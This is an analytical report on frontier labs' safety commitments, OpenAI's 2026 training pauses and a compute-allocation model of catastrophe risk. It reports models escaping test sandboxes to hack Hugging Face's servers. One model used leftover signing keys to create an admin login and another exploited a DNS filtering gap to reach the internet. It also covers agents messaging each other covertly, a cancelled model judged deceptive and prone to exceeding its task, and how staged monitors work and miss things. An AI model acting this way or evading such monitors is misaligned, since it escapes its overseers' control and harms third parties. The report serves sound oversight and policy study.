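| Both cut corners until neither gains by changing | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| A promises full safety, and B believes it and responds | 1 | 0.82 | 33% | 12% |
| B is reckless, and A holds out | 1 | 0.2 | 2% | 78% |
| B is reckless, and A relaxes somewhat | 0.6 | 0.2 | 18% | 73% |
| B is reckless, and A stays just above B | 0.21 | 0.2 | 49% | 80% |

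If Lab B also fears disaster, a firm promise by Lab A to keep its safety standards reduces the chance of disaster from 50 to 12 percent, because B has less reason to hurry. B wins two thirds of the time, but A's expected payoff still rises from 0.25 to 0.33. These gains depend on B believing the promise. If A reserves the right to lower its standards when B does, B has to plan for that, and much of the benefit disappears.

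The labs' argument has some merit when the rival is reckless. Lab A has almost no chance of winning if it holds out, and relaxing somewhat lowers the overall risk, though only from 78 to 73 percent. But if A relaxes until it is barely safer than B, the overall risk rises above 78 percent. OpenAI's condition that it must stay "more protective" than the other developer therefore does little on its own to limit the risk. That depends mostly on the condition about overall risk, and OpenAI itself judges whether it has met that condition.

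Labs also copy each other's better ideas, which the race model leaves out. OpenAI's 2025 framework notes that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's, and that Meta's framework informed its criteria for which risks to track. GovAI says company frameworks have been a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union. If a lab weakens its policy because of one careless rival, it may also give the other labs a worse example to follow.

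On balance, Anthropic gave up its promise too early. It could have kept the promise until a careless rival had caught up, and said in advance what evidence would justify dropping it. OpenAI's clause at least requires something to happen before OpenAI can use it.

### Whether outsiders could tell

If OpenAI uses its clause as written, it must acknowledge this publicly. But the lack of an acknowledgement doesn't show that OpenAI has kept its safeguards in place, because it could have lowered them through its ordinary review, which also takes rivals' launches into account and requires no announcement. OpenAI also sets no deadline for the acknowledgement and doesn't say who would receive the information that supports it.

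An outsider could look for weaker safeguards by comparing system cards from before and after a rival's launch, or by asking an external evaluator to repeat the same tests. But there is no fixed level to compare the safeguards with. OpenAI describes those in its framework as illustrative and says they aren't a definitive checklist. Even a clear drop wouldn't show why the lab made the change. It might have loosened a filter because a competitor has none, or because the old one kept blocking harmless questions from biology students.

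Anthropic's Risk Reports should make its reasoning easier to follow, but the section on competitors is required only if Anthropic decides that the industry's risk is high and that it is relying on the comparison. Outsiders also can't easily check the two promises to delay, which depend on evidence about competitors' unreleased models and safeguards. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack enough information to know whether the promises apply, so in nearly every case it could truthfully say that the evidence wasn't clear.

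The company's own employees are probably the best check. At least 200 of them must receive the full Risk Report, and they can report a suspected breach anonymously. Until July 2026, all staff with regular clearance were entitled to the full version. An outside review is required only if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits important information, but the Long-Term Benefit Trust can request one at any time.

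A lab can also avoid the question by changing the policy. Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy in less than three years, five of them in 2026. Some changes made it stricter and others looser. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that its current security standard must withstand, saying they added little to the risks in question. But it keeps a public log of the changes and its reasons, so readers can see what it has loosened and when, and compare the dates with its rivals' launches.

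## OpenAI's training pause and shelved release in 2026

In August and September 2026, OpenAI twice stopped training some of its most capable models, and it cancelled a model it had planned to release in October. This is the clearest public case of a leading lab putting safety work ahead of building and releasing stronger models. But OpenAI kept selling its existing products throughout, and outsiders must rely mostly on the company's own statements to confirm what it stopped.

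### The August pause

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. The models got out of their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's security monitoring flagged unusual activity on 19 July, eight days after the models first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the hacking.

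OpenAI responded by blocking any work in which frontier models in its research clusters could run code or use tools to access the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then decided job by job what else could safely resume.

The second warning, on 7 August, concerned Astra, a model OpenAI was preparing for release. Astra did so well in preliminary tests that the company said it "cannot rule out" the Critical level for cybersecurity, according to a news report on the website of US Rep. Lieu's office. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets from a general instruction. OpenAI says Astra took no part in the Hugging Face attack. But Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a model from the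 same family that used signing keys left behind by other agents to create an administrator login.

On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models meant for release. It had used the time to harden its research systems, attack them to find weaknesses, and extend its monitoring. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while it ran smaller training jobs and tests to gather evidence of alignment. Many jobs involving Astra were also waiting for more secure systems, with safety and alignment research due to move first.

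OpenAI also moved staff to security, safety and alignment, but didn't say how many. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that work on customer products continued. According to *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026), from a Chinese business news outlet, Sam Altman said that OpenAI still expected to launch a new model soon and that the pause would affect later releases. GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September, 16 days after the announcement. The safety work in August took time from research on future models, but it didn't delay any launch that outsiders can identify.

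### The second halt and the cancelled model

On 20 September, another model got onto the internet during training. It was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that turns web names into addresses, and used that gap to reach a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and later paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). This halt was broader than August's, though ChatGPT and OpenAI's developer service again continued as normal.

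OpenAI announced the second halt on 25 September. Hours earlier, it had disclosed that it was reviewing several incidents from the summer in which its agents went beyond their instructions on US government websites (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

Three days later, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what users had asked without checking with them (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). It did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within its authorised task and one of how it reported what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). These faults matter more in a model that works alone, and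 OpenAI had expected GPT-6.1 Astra to be much better at tasks without human help.

In 2024, OpenAI's fallback plan for GPT-4o was to launch an older version on the same date. In 2026, it cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because of poor test results. Cancelling was easier than it might have been at another time, because OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra at the start of the month and GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna only the week before, according to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. OpenAI also probably couldn't have fixed GPT-6.1 Astra quickly, since it had just stopped training its most capable models.

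OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, so customers who had expected a new Astra model in October waited two and a half to seven weeks longer. SecureBio had received an early variant on 26 October, three days after OpenAI announced that training had resumed. Three days is very little time to train such a model, so most of the training probably happened before the halt. GPT-6.2 Astra may be a repaired GPT-6.1 Astra or a separate model that was already well advanced.

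### What became of the held run

It is unclear what happened to OpenAI's largest planned run, which was still on hold on 26 August. On 23 October, OpenAI said it had resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models, after tightening security and barring internet access during training, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. That statement is consistent with OpenAI having started the held run, shrunk it, replaced it or dropped it. If the run was due to begin by 18 August and began on 23 October, it started at least nine weeks late.

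OpenAI said it would not restart the run that reached the internet in September, but would begin a new one with more alignment training, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报.

Before it resumed training, OpenAI built an offline environment and had its own strongest models attack it. According to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, the models found ways out of the hardened virtual machines, new routes to the internet and ways to communicate between tasks that were meant to be isolated. These results are useful evidence that the company spent the pause on real engineering, although it chose both the test and the standard for passing.

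### The new monitoring and its 20 percent

Before the breach, OpenAI monitored the work it considered riskiest, but its monitors weren't running on the tests that led to the attack. The system it announced in August works in stages:

1. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces.
2. If they pick up something suspicious, they pass it to larger AI investigators, which read the model's reasoning and check its actions for signs of break-ins, data theft, destruction or attempts to defeat safeguards.
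3. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If the model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams.
4. If those teams can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

OpenAI says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. But OpenAI had improved the monitors using what it learned from the breach, so this amounts to testing them on a case they had been tuned to catch.

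The September incident was a fairer test. The monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model kept running for another two and a half hours, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). According to 北京商报, human reviewers received the alert within three minutes. If the alert had the highest priority, staff should have stopped the run about two hours sooner.

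Monitoring also has a weakness that more compute may not fix. Models don't always write their reasoning down, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September that advanced ones can manipulate what they write. The investigators partly depend on written reasoning, though the first-stage detectors don't.

The monitoring uses a lot of compute, which OpenAI estimates at "roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored". That is a share of the covered work, not of all OpenAI's compute. If the monitoring covers a tenth of the compute, it adds 2 percent of the total (0.2 × 0.1).

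| Share of all compute that the monitoring covers | Added compute as a share of the total |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1% |
| 10% | 2% |
| 30% | 6% |
| 60% | 12% |

OpenAI's August statement doesn't give the share covered, so outsiders can't tell which row is right. Two percent of the $50 billion OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026 would be $1 billion.

The 20 percent overhead applies only to inference, so monitoring adds a smaller percentage to the compute for a full training run. In reinforcement learning, a model first generates many attempts at a task, which is inference, and the lab then uses the results to adjust the model. If generating the attempts takes 60 percent of a run's compute, monitoring them would add 12 percent to the run's total. OpenAI warns that the overhead varies substantially between kinds of work, so the 20 percent is a rough average.

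The monitored share has grown since then. By 18 November, OpenAI was monitoring most internal and external uses of its models, including all internal uses with tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). Applying the August rate to this wider coverage would be a mistake, because screening an ordinary ChatGPT conversation may need much less compute than watching an agent that can run code.

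Constantin reported that OpenAI says it won't bill customers for the overhead, but that doesn't settle what the company will give up to cover it.

### What the pause signals

A lab that cares about safety and a lab that only wants to look careful can publish the same statement. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner (2023), in *Decoding Intentions*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), suggest looking for costly signals. These are statements or actions for which the sender pays a price, or will pay one if it breaks its word. The price might be money, reputation or political standing. Such a signal is informative if someone who didn't mean it would find it too expensive. (Helen Toner was on OpenAI's board when the paper came out, and it compared the company unfavourably with Anthropic.)

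The paper describes four ways a signal can be costly, and OpenAI's actions include an example of each. The weeks of lost training are a sunk cost, because OpenAI can't get them back. Monitoring is an instalment cost, which OpenAI must keep bearing. OpenAI tied its hands by saying it would resume training "only when we are confident" in additional safeguards, since it would lose credibility if it restarted without them. The offline training environment is a reducible cost, incurred at the start but partly recoverable if the environment prevents later interruptions.

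A signal also has to be visible, and much of this one wasn't.

| Action | Cost to OpenAI | What outsiders could observe |
|---|---|---|
| Two-week halt in August | Delay to later models | OpenAI's announcement |
| Largest planned run on hold | Delay of unknown length | OpenAI's announcements |
| Wider halt, 25 September to 23 October | Four weeks without the affected work on its most capable models | OpenAI's announcements |
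| No release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Lost sales and wasted training | The missing launch, but not the full test results |
| New monitoring | About 20 percent extra on covered inference | OpenAI's estimate |

The August statement gave the length of the halt, two weeks, but no dates. 财联社's *OpenAI又宣布“暂缓前沿模型训练* (2026), a Chinese financial news report, pointed out that the halt must have begun at least two weeks before the announcement. Outsiders therefore had no chance to watch for it.

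METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, independently investigated the alignment problems behind the breach, but their investigation was not an audit of the pause. OpenAI has since let assessors into the company, but they began in November, after training had resumed. OpenAI expects to need another pause, which the assessors may be able to observe.

OpenAI has not published a total cost, although it says the security work brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Experts told Forlini that the compute for investigating the hack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. At a spending rate of $50 billion a year, even the higher figure equals less than three hours of OpenAI's spending on compute.

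The training halt may have hurt OpenAI less than it seems, because the company was short of chips and could use them for other work. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that in September OpenAI temporarily stopped new sign-ups for its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because heavy use of Astra had strained its capacity. Chips freed by the halt could have served those customers, though there is no evidence that OpenAI moved them. The main harm was probably that OpenAI lost time against competitors.

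The cancelled release is the strongest signal of the five. OpenAI gave up a product that was weeks from launch, and anyone could see that the launch didn't happen. The company also had to admit that its newest model was more deceptive than the previous one.

### Other reasons to pause

OpenAI had other reasons to pause, which makes the pause weaker evidence that it is sincere about safety. Suppose an observer thinks a lab is equally likely to be sincere about safety or to only want to look good. If a sincere lab would pause 80 percent of the time and an insincere one 20 percent, seeing a pause raises the observer's confidence that the lab is sincere from 50 to 80 percent. A public scandal gives an insincere lab more to gain from pausing. If it would then pause 60 percent of the time, the observer's confidence rises only to 57 percent.

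OpenAI had a reputation to repair. In late May, about six weeks before the attack, some of its staff had noticed agents leaving each other messages and getting onto the internet, but the people who handled a related security incident in July didn't understand how significant this was. Hugging Face's chief executive told Forlini that keeping close track of agents' logs was "101 of agent monitoring". OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". That is hard to accept in full, because the company's own statement lists the breach as one of two developments that added urgency to the work.

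OpenAI also faced legal and political risks. Its models had broken into another company's servers, and members of Congress had introduced an AI Kill Switch Act that same month. OpenAI's safety framework required safeguards for a Critical model during development, and the company has published a separate document linking its practices to California's AI transparency law and the European Union's code for AI developers. If OpenAI had ignored the framework, it might have had to answer to regulators as well as critics. That risk explains the restrictions on Astra better than it explains the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra, because none of the framework's capability thresholds covers deception.

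财联社 introduced the August announcement as the latest fashion among American labs for showing off their models' capabilities. Commenters quoted by 刘 suspected that a safety pause could become a convenient excuse for a training run that had gone badly. Outsiders can't rule this out for the run OpenAI put on hold. The same suspicion is less plausible for GPT-6.1 Astra, because a lab looking for an excuse would be unlikely to choose one that makes its product sound untrustworthy.

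OpenAI's finances are some evidence that it was sincere, because they gave it strong reasons to keep training and launching. According to 刘, investors were disappointed that OpenAI's revenue had grown only 18 percent in the second quarter, to $6.7 billion, while its operating loss had widened to $12.3 billion. Anthropic had disclosed more than $11.5 billion in revenue for the same quarter.

OpenAI's decisions may have had different motives. The breach and the framework made some halt in August likely, whatever the company's leaders believed. OpenAI had more freedom to decide how long the second halt lasted and what to do about GPT-6.1 Astra, so those decisions are better evidence of what it was willing to give up.

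### Rivals and staff

Anthropic said in August that it didn't need to slow down, according to Constantin, although it had disclosed break-ins by its own models during safety tests. A lab gives up more by halting if its main rival carries on, which makes OpenAI's pause a somewhat stronger signal. But Anthropic may have done more than its statement implied. 北京商报 later reported that it had moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability teams, frozen the configuration of some training environments and paused non-essential training. If that second-hand account is right, it is a rare case where outsiders have a figure for staff moved from products to safety.

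In an essay published on 6 September, Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until shared safety standards were in place, and he wanted the labs' safety frameworks to become mandatory, with outside enforcement. But he thought the need for defensive systems was the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly. Kahn (2026) called this reasoning circular in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, and noted that the essay came out only days after OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had rated Critical for cybersecurity.

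On 24 November, Axios reported that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. In internal tests, both companies had found it hard to contain or control models far more powerful than their public ones. Some insiders thought they could fix the problem, while others wanted training to stop. The sources are anonymous, but their worries make it less likely that the pauses were only for show.

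Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back, but that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. The Hugging Face breach supports Anthropic's point, because OpenAI had never planned to release the model that did most of the damage.

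## A model of who gives up compute for safety: customers or research

A lab that wants more compute for safety and can't get more chips has to take it from its customers or from the research that makes its models stronger. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, built a mathematical model of this choice. In the model, the lab should usually take compute from customers when research uses half of the total, but should take it from research once research uses more than about 64 percent. The model's probabilities of catastrophe depend on assumptions, so its comparisons between policies are more useful than the probabilities themselves.

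### How the model works

The model covers a "takeoff period" in which AI increasingly speeds up its own development. It starts when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when AI outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed, the period lasts 18 months. A regulator decides how one lab divides its compute during the period, aiming to minimise the chance of a catastrophe, defined as humans permanently losing control of AI.

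The lab puts a share *x* of its compute into capability research, *s* into safety research and *i* into serving customers, so

*x* + *s* + *i* = 1

At full speed the shares are 50, 5 and 45 percent. Total compute, *K*, doubles every six months, so even a constant share means a growing number of chips.

Capability, *F*, rises from 0 at the start of the period to 1 at the end, at the pace

φ(*F*) × (*xK*)^ε

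Here *xK* is the compute used for capability research, and φ(*F*) is the productivity of that research. Gan assumes productivity is ten times as high at the end as at the start, because better models do research faster. The exponent ε measures how strongly the pace responds to compute. Gan sets it at 1/2, so halving the research share cuts the pace to about 71 percent of what it was (the square root of one half). The lab then finishes in 22.1 months instead of 18. The delay would be 7.5 months if the lab's compute weren't growing, but a slowed lab has more chips by the time it reaches the later stages.

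Safety research builds a stock of knowledge, *S*, which grows each month by

0.086 × (½ + ½√(*s*/0.05))

At a 5 percent safety share, half of the learning needs no dedicated compute and might come, for example, from studying models already in use. The other half grows with the square root of the safety share, so doubling the share to 10 percent speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

The danger per month is

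[*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × pace] × e^(−*S*)

The first term, *h*, is the danger of having a model of a given capability around for a month. The second, *k*, is the danger of moving to a stronger model that nobody yet understands. Knowledge lowers both in the same proportion, and continues to do so for every later model. A year of safety research at the 5 percent share cuts all later danger to about 36 percent of what it would have been. Adding up the danger over the whole period gives a total, *H*, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*).

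### The baseline, worked through

Gan lets customers lose at most 11.5 percent of the value of the services they would have received during the takeoff period. That value is proportional to the square root of their compute, so their share of compute can fall by 22 percent, from 45 to 35.2 percent (√(35.2/45) ≈ 0.885). Safety research gets the difference, and its share rises from 5 to 14.8 percent.

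The lab then learns 36 percent faster. By month 18, it has about 2.1 units of safety knowledge instead of 1.55, and the danger is 43 percent lower. The gap is smaller in earlier months, so *H* falls by less, 38 percent, from 1.39 to 0.86. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57.7 percent.

Using the safety compute early reduces the probability of catastrophe more for the same loss to customers. In the best schedule Gan found, safety research starts with more than a third of all compute and falls to 5 percent by about month 15, and the probability of catastrophe is 51 percent. Knowledge gained early protects against nearly all of the danger still to come. Giving a share of compute to safety early also takes less from customers than giving the same share later, because the lab has fewer chips and its models are less useful.

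The 75 percent is an input to the model, taken from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. The proposals give the figure only "for the sake of example". Gan treats it as the upper end of a range and repeats the calculation with lower figures. Research keeps 50 percent of compute in every row of this table.

| Safety share | If full speed means 75% | If it means 25% | If it means 10% |
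|---|---|---|---|
| 5% throughout | 75% | 25% | 10% |
| 14.8% throughout | 57.7% | 16.3% | 6.3% |
| Over a third at first, falling to 5% | 51.0% | 13.8% | 5.3% |

The constant 14.8 percent share removes the same 38 percent of *H* in each column, so a reader who thinks 75 percent is absurd can still use the comparison between policies if the other assumptions hold.

### Why it matters where the chips come from

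If customers give up the compute, capability research keeps all its chips and every new capability arrives on time, but customers get less service in the meantime. If research gives up the compute, customers keep their share but every later capability is delayed. Each percentage point taken from research delays the end of the takeoff period by 0.11 months, or a little over three days.

That delay gives safety researchers longer to learn before each new level of capability, but the lab also spends longer at each level with a model that could do harm. On Gan's numbers the extra learning matters more, and a point taken from research removes 25 percent more danger than a point taken from customers. Taking the point from customers would remove more danger if safety research were less than about a sixth as productive as Gan assumes.

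The delay also hurts customers, because they wait longer for better models and possibly for more chips. When the takeoff period ends, the lab no longer needs its capability research, which frees half of its compute. If customers can use all of that at once, their share rises from 45 to 95 percent, so each month of delay keeps them from a large improvement. If they can't use any of it, perhaps because chips installed for training are poorly suited to serving customers, their share stays at 45 percent and they lose much less from the delay.

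The next table compares the two sources of compute, starting from the 14.8 percent safety share. The loss is measured in Gan's index of the value of services, in which the whole 11.5 percent budget is 3.61 units.

| Source of one more point for safety | Fall in *H* | Cost if customers can use all the freed chips | Cost if they can use none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 0.033 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Capability research | 0.041 | 0.66 | 0.37 |

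In the first case, taking compute for safety from customers reduces *H* more per unit of cost than taking it from research (0.084 against 0.062). In the second case, taking it from research reduces *H* more (0.111 against 0.084). The two reductions are equal if customers end up with 63.5 percent of compute after the takeoff period.

### When the answer flips

The similar figure of 64 percent is a different threshold, for the share of compute that research holds at the start. Above it, taking compute from research does less harm than taking it from customers, even if customers could use every freed chip. When research holds 50 percent of a lab's compute, losing one percentage point removes 2 percent of its compute and delays the lab by more than three days. When research holds 65 percent, the same point is only 1.5 percent of its compute, and the delay is about two and a half days. Customers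 also start with less compute when research holds this much, so each point they lose hurts them more.

Below a research share of 42 percent, customers should give up compute for safety even if they can't use the freed chips. Between 42 and 64 percent, whether customers or research should give it up depends on how many of the freed chips customers can use.

Real labs fall on both sides of the upper threshold. OpenAI's estimated research share was above it in 2024 and below it in 2025, so the model's result for OpenAI could have changed within a year.

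Two other assumptions can reverse the answer just as easily. One is how quickly extra compute loses its value to customers. Gan chose a square root for this, but if the value levels off much faster, research should give up the compute regardless of what customers can use. Gan notes that short-run estimates of how buyers respond to the price of AI output suggest this faster levelling off. That weakens the case for taking compute from customers, although buyers may respond more over a longer period.

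The other factor is the size of the sacrifice. As customers lose more compute, each further percentage point hurts them more, and once the safety budget exceeds about 30 percent of the compute used to serve them, taking it from research does less harm in every case. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) examines a much larger sacrifice, in which a lab puts all its compute into safety research before resuming development. Because compute grows during the delay, a lab that starts a year late can follow the original schedule with an eighth of its compute instead of half and give the rest to safety. In one version, the probability of catastrophe falls to 8 percent, but customers get no service for the first two years.

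### How far to trust the numbers

The model's weakest input is the productivity of safety research. Gan acknowledges in the same paper that nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes. The figure of 0.086 comes from another of the AI Futures Project's illustrative judgments, that strict regulation could reduce the risk from 75 to about 40 percent, which Gan treats as the effect of a 12-month pause. If safety research is a quarter as productive and the underlying dangers stay the same, the chance of catastrophe in the model is 98 percent at full speed, and raising the safety share to 14.5 percent lowers it only to 97 percent.

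Gan also assumed that half the danger comes from having models around and half from moving to stronger ones, that three quarters of it falls in the second half of the rise in capability, and that all of it ends with the takeoff period. Changing any one of these assumptions barely affects whether customers or research should give up compute. But if the danger continues after the takeoff period, the probability of catastrophe can exceed 99 percent even with the extra safety work.

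The value of ε matters more for the choice between customers and research. The compute for safety should come from research if ε is below 0.31 and from customers if it is above 0.85, whatever happens to the freed chips. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) shows how uncertain the value of ε is.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* presents two statistical models. In one, researchers can easily make up for a shortage of compute, which suggests a low ε. In the other, they can hardly make up for it, so ε could be close to 1 for a lab short of chips.

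Labs could narrow this down with little effort. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) suggests asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the compute and the same staff. An answer of 41 percent would match Gan's assumption. If the answer is below about 24 percent, the compute for safety should come from research, and if it is above about 80 percent, it should come from customers.

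### Rivals

The main model has one lab, which does what the regulator tells it. The model represents competitors only by a rule that no capability may arrive more than 12 months late. The lab's compute grows at the same rate whatever the lab does, although a real lab that serves fewer customers has less money for its next chips.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) adds competitors, using a model related to the race models that apply to labs' safety policies. In it, three labs each put 50 percent of their compute into capability research, with the same 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If one lab cuts its research to almost nothing, the other two cut theirs only to 35 percent of compute, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent. If all three cut to almost nothing, it falls to 6 percent. One lab acting alone achieves about 27 percent of the reduction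 that all three would achieve together.

Racing also changes who gives up compute for safety. When a rule raises every lab's safety share from 5 to 10 percent, the labs increase their research share from 50 to about 59 percent, and customers lose compute to both safety and research. At a safety share of 25 percent, research takes all the rest and customers get nothing. That result is exaggerated because the labs in this version of the model don't care about revenue, but it shows that a minimum safety share needn't slow capability research on its own.

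### Spillover

Spillover is the most important uncertainty for a regulator who has to fix the shares in advance. Gan tests 13 versions of how safety research might work, including weaker productivity and knowledge that loses value as models improve. In the ten versions without spillover, the best fixed division of compute comes within 0.15 percentage points of what a fully informed regulator could achieve with the 11.5 percent budget. In the other three, the gap can reach 5.9 points.

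In the spillover versions, a chip used for safety research advances capability a fifth as much as a chip used for capability research. Moving compute from capability research to safety then causes less delay and customers lose less, so the lab can do more safety work. A regulator who doesn't know about the spillover asks for too little safety work. In one version, the fixed division leaves a 58.7 percent chance of catastrophe, and an informed choice would have lowered it to 53.2 percent.

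This exercise assumes that the regulator can see which chips are used for safety research. In practice, the lab decides what to label as safety research. *Safetywashing* (2024) warns that work by safety teams often counts as safety research by default, and that companies may present gains in capability as progress on safety. Labs can also do this in good faith. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) gives the example of making models more truthful, which can also make them more capable.

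Suppose half of the extra compute in Gan's baseline goes to capability research, but the lab counts it all as safety work. The lab reports a safety share of 14.8 percent, but the true share is 9.9 percent. Safety learning speeds up by 20 percent instead of 36 percent, and capability research grows from 50 to 54.9 percent of compute. Customers give up the same amount of compute for much less protection, and stronger models arrive sooner.

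The AI Futures Project expects most research to be a mixture of safety and capability research, and proposes making labs publish the code and results from their safety compute. A lab that used this compute for capability research would then be using its own compute to produce results that its competitors could also use. But labs might keep their best code out of safety experiments to avoid revealing it, which would make the experiments less relevant to their real models.

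### A lab short of chips at launch

A launch adds customers just as the lab wants chips for safety work and for its next model. Under Gan's baseline, if research uses about half of the compute and customers would use more if they could, the lab should limit the launch. It could admit users gradually or lower their usage limits, without changing its research schedule. If research uses well over 64 percent of the compute, the lab should slow work on the next model instead.

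Gan thinks Anthropic is in the second position, since serving paying customers accounted for at most 27 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026, though not all of the rest went to research. Gan infers from Anthropic's shortage of compute that it already holds back capacity it could sell, because it values research more than the lost revenue. If so, its customers have already given up a good deal of compute, and the next chips for safety should come from capability research. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on how much of Anthropic's compute actually goes to research, which the company hasn't published.

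The case for spending early applies to safety research that will still be useful for later models. Much of the work before a launch instead tests one particular model and can't start until that model exists, so the case for spending early is no reason to shorten those tests. It does give a lab reason to keep launches from delaying its longer-term safety research, because a year's delay leaves every model released that year without the benefit.

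A lab that raises the share of its compute spent on safety from 5 to 15 percent should also tell outsiders which use shrank. Its next model is still on schedule if the compute came from serving customers, but should arrive later if it came from research.

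## Anthropic's estimate that 6 percent of research compute goes to safety

On 17 September 2026, Anthropic published an estimate that safety work had used about 6 percent of its research and development compute during one week in July. Anthropic specified the total and the period, whereas OpenAI never made clear what its promised 20 percent was a share of. A rough conversion using Anthropic's accounts puts safety research at 3 to 5 percent of its total compute spending. The 6 percent estimate depends on approximate labels, though, and that week may not be typical.

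### The week in July

Wheatley reports that Anthropic released the figure days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the leading labs to coordinate a slowdown. The figure was part of a set of measurements meant to help the public follow the pace of AI development. Anthropic also measured how much of its AI research is done by AI and how well it oversees its AI agents.

Safety work used about 6 percent of research and development compute in the measured period, 13 to 20 July, and AI-driven research and development used about 12 percent, according to EconoTimes. These categories may overlap, because AI agents can do safety research. If agents did none of the safety work, the two categories together used about 18 percent of research and development compute. If agents did all of it, about half of the AI-driven compute went to safety.

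Anthropic discussed limiting the share of compute available to AI research agents as a way to control the pace of development. If agents do much of the safety research, that limit would slow safety research too. Anthropic also discussed reserving compute for safety work, which avoids this problem but gives a lab more reason to stretch its definition of safety.

A single week may be unrepresentative because some safety work comes in bursts. Suppose a lab launches a model every ten weeks and uses 12 percent of its research compute for safety in the two weeks before each launch and 4 percent in the other eight. The average is 5.6 percent, but measuring any one week would give either 4 or 12 percent.

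Comparing the July figure with a later one could also mislead, because safety's share can fall even as safety compute grows. According to Gan, Anthropic's spending on compute doubled about every six months between mid-2025 and mid-2026. If research compute doubled while safety compute grew by half, the safety share would fall from 6 to 4.5 percent. Anthropic calls its numbers a snapshot and expects them to shift if the labs coordinate a slowdown.

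### How Anthropic labelled the work

To calculate the 6 percent, Anthropic had to decide which computing jobs were safety work. Gan writes that it relied on "best-effort labels". This fits Anthropic's statement to investors that it plans and assesses its compute as a whole, not workload by workload. The 6 percent is therefore probably an estimate, made afterward, of how compute was used that week, and not a budget that managers had set in advance and that safety researchers could hold them to.

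Small labelling errors could change the estimate substantially because there is far more capability research than safety research. If 3 percent of other research was mislabelled as safety, with no other errors, the true safety share would be about 3 percent. If the labels instead missed a third of the safety work, the true share would be 9 percent.

Anthropic used a more detailed method to measure AI's role in research. IT之家 reports that the company drew about 15,000 model development tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then studied how staff and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model graded how automated they were. If Anthropic broke down its compute into similar categories, outsiders could see what the 6 percent includes and recalculate it using their own definition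 of safety.

The definition of safety research matters most for borderline work, such as post-training that makes a model both safer and more useful. Anthropic's figure probably excludes the classifiers that screen customers' requests, because it covers only research compute and the classifiers are part of serving customers.

Counting the classifiers as safety research could raise safety's share of research compute considerably. In Dean and Larsen's illustrative breakdown, the share would rise from 5.9 percent, almost exactly Anthropic's estimate, to 11 percent.

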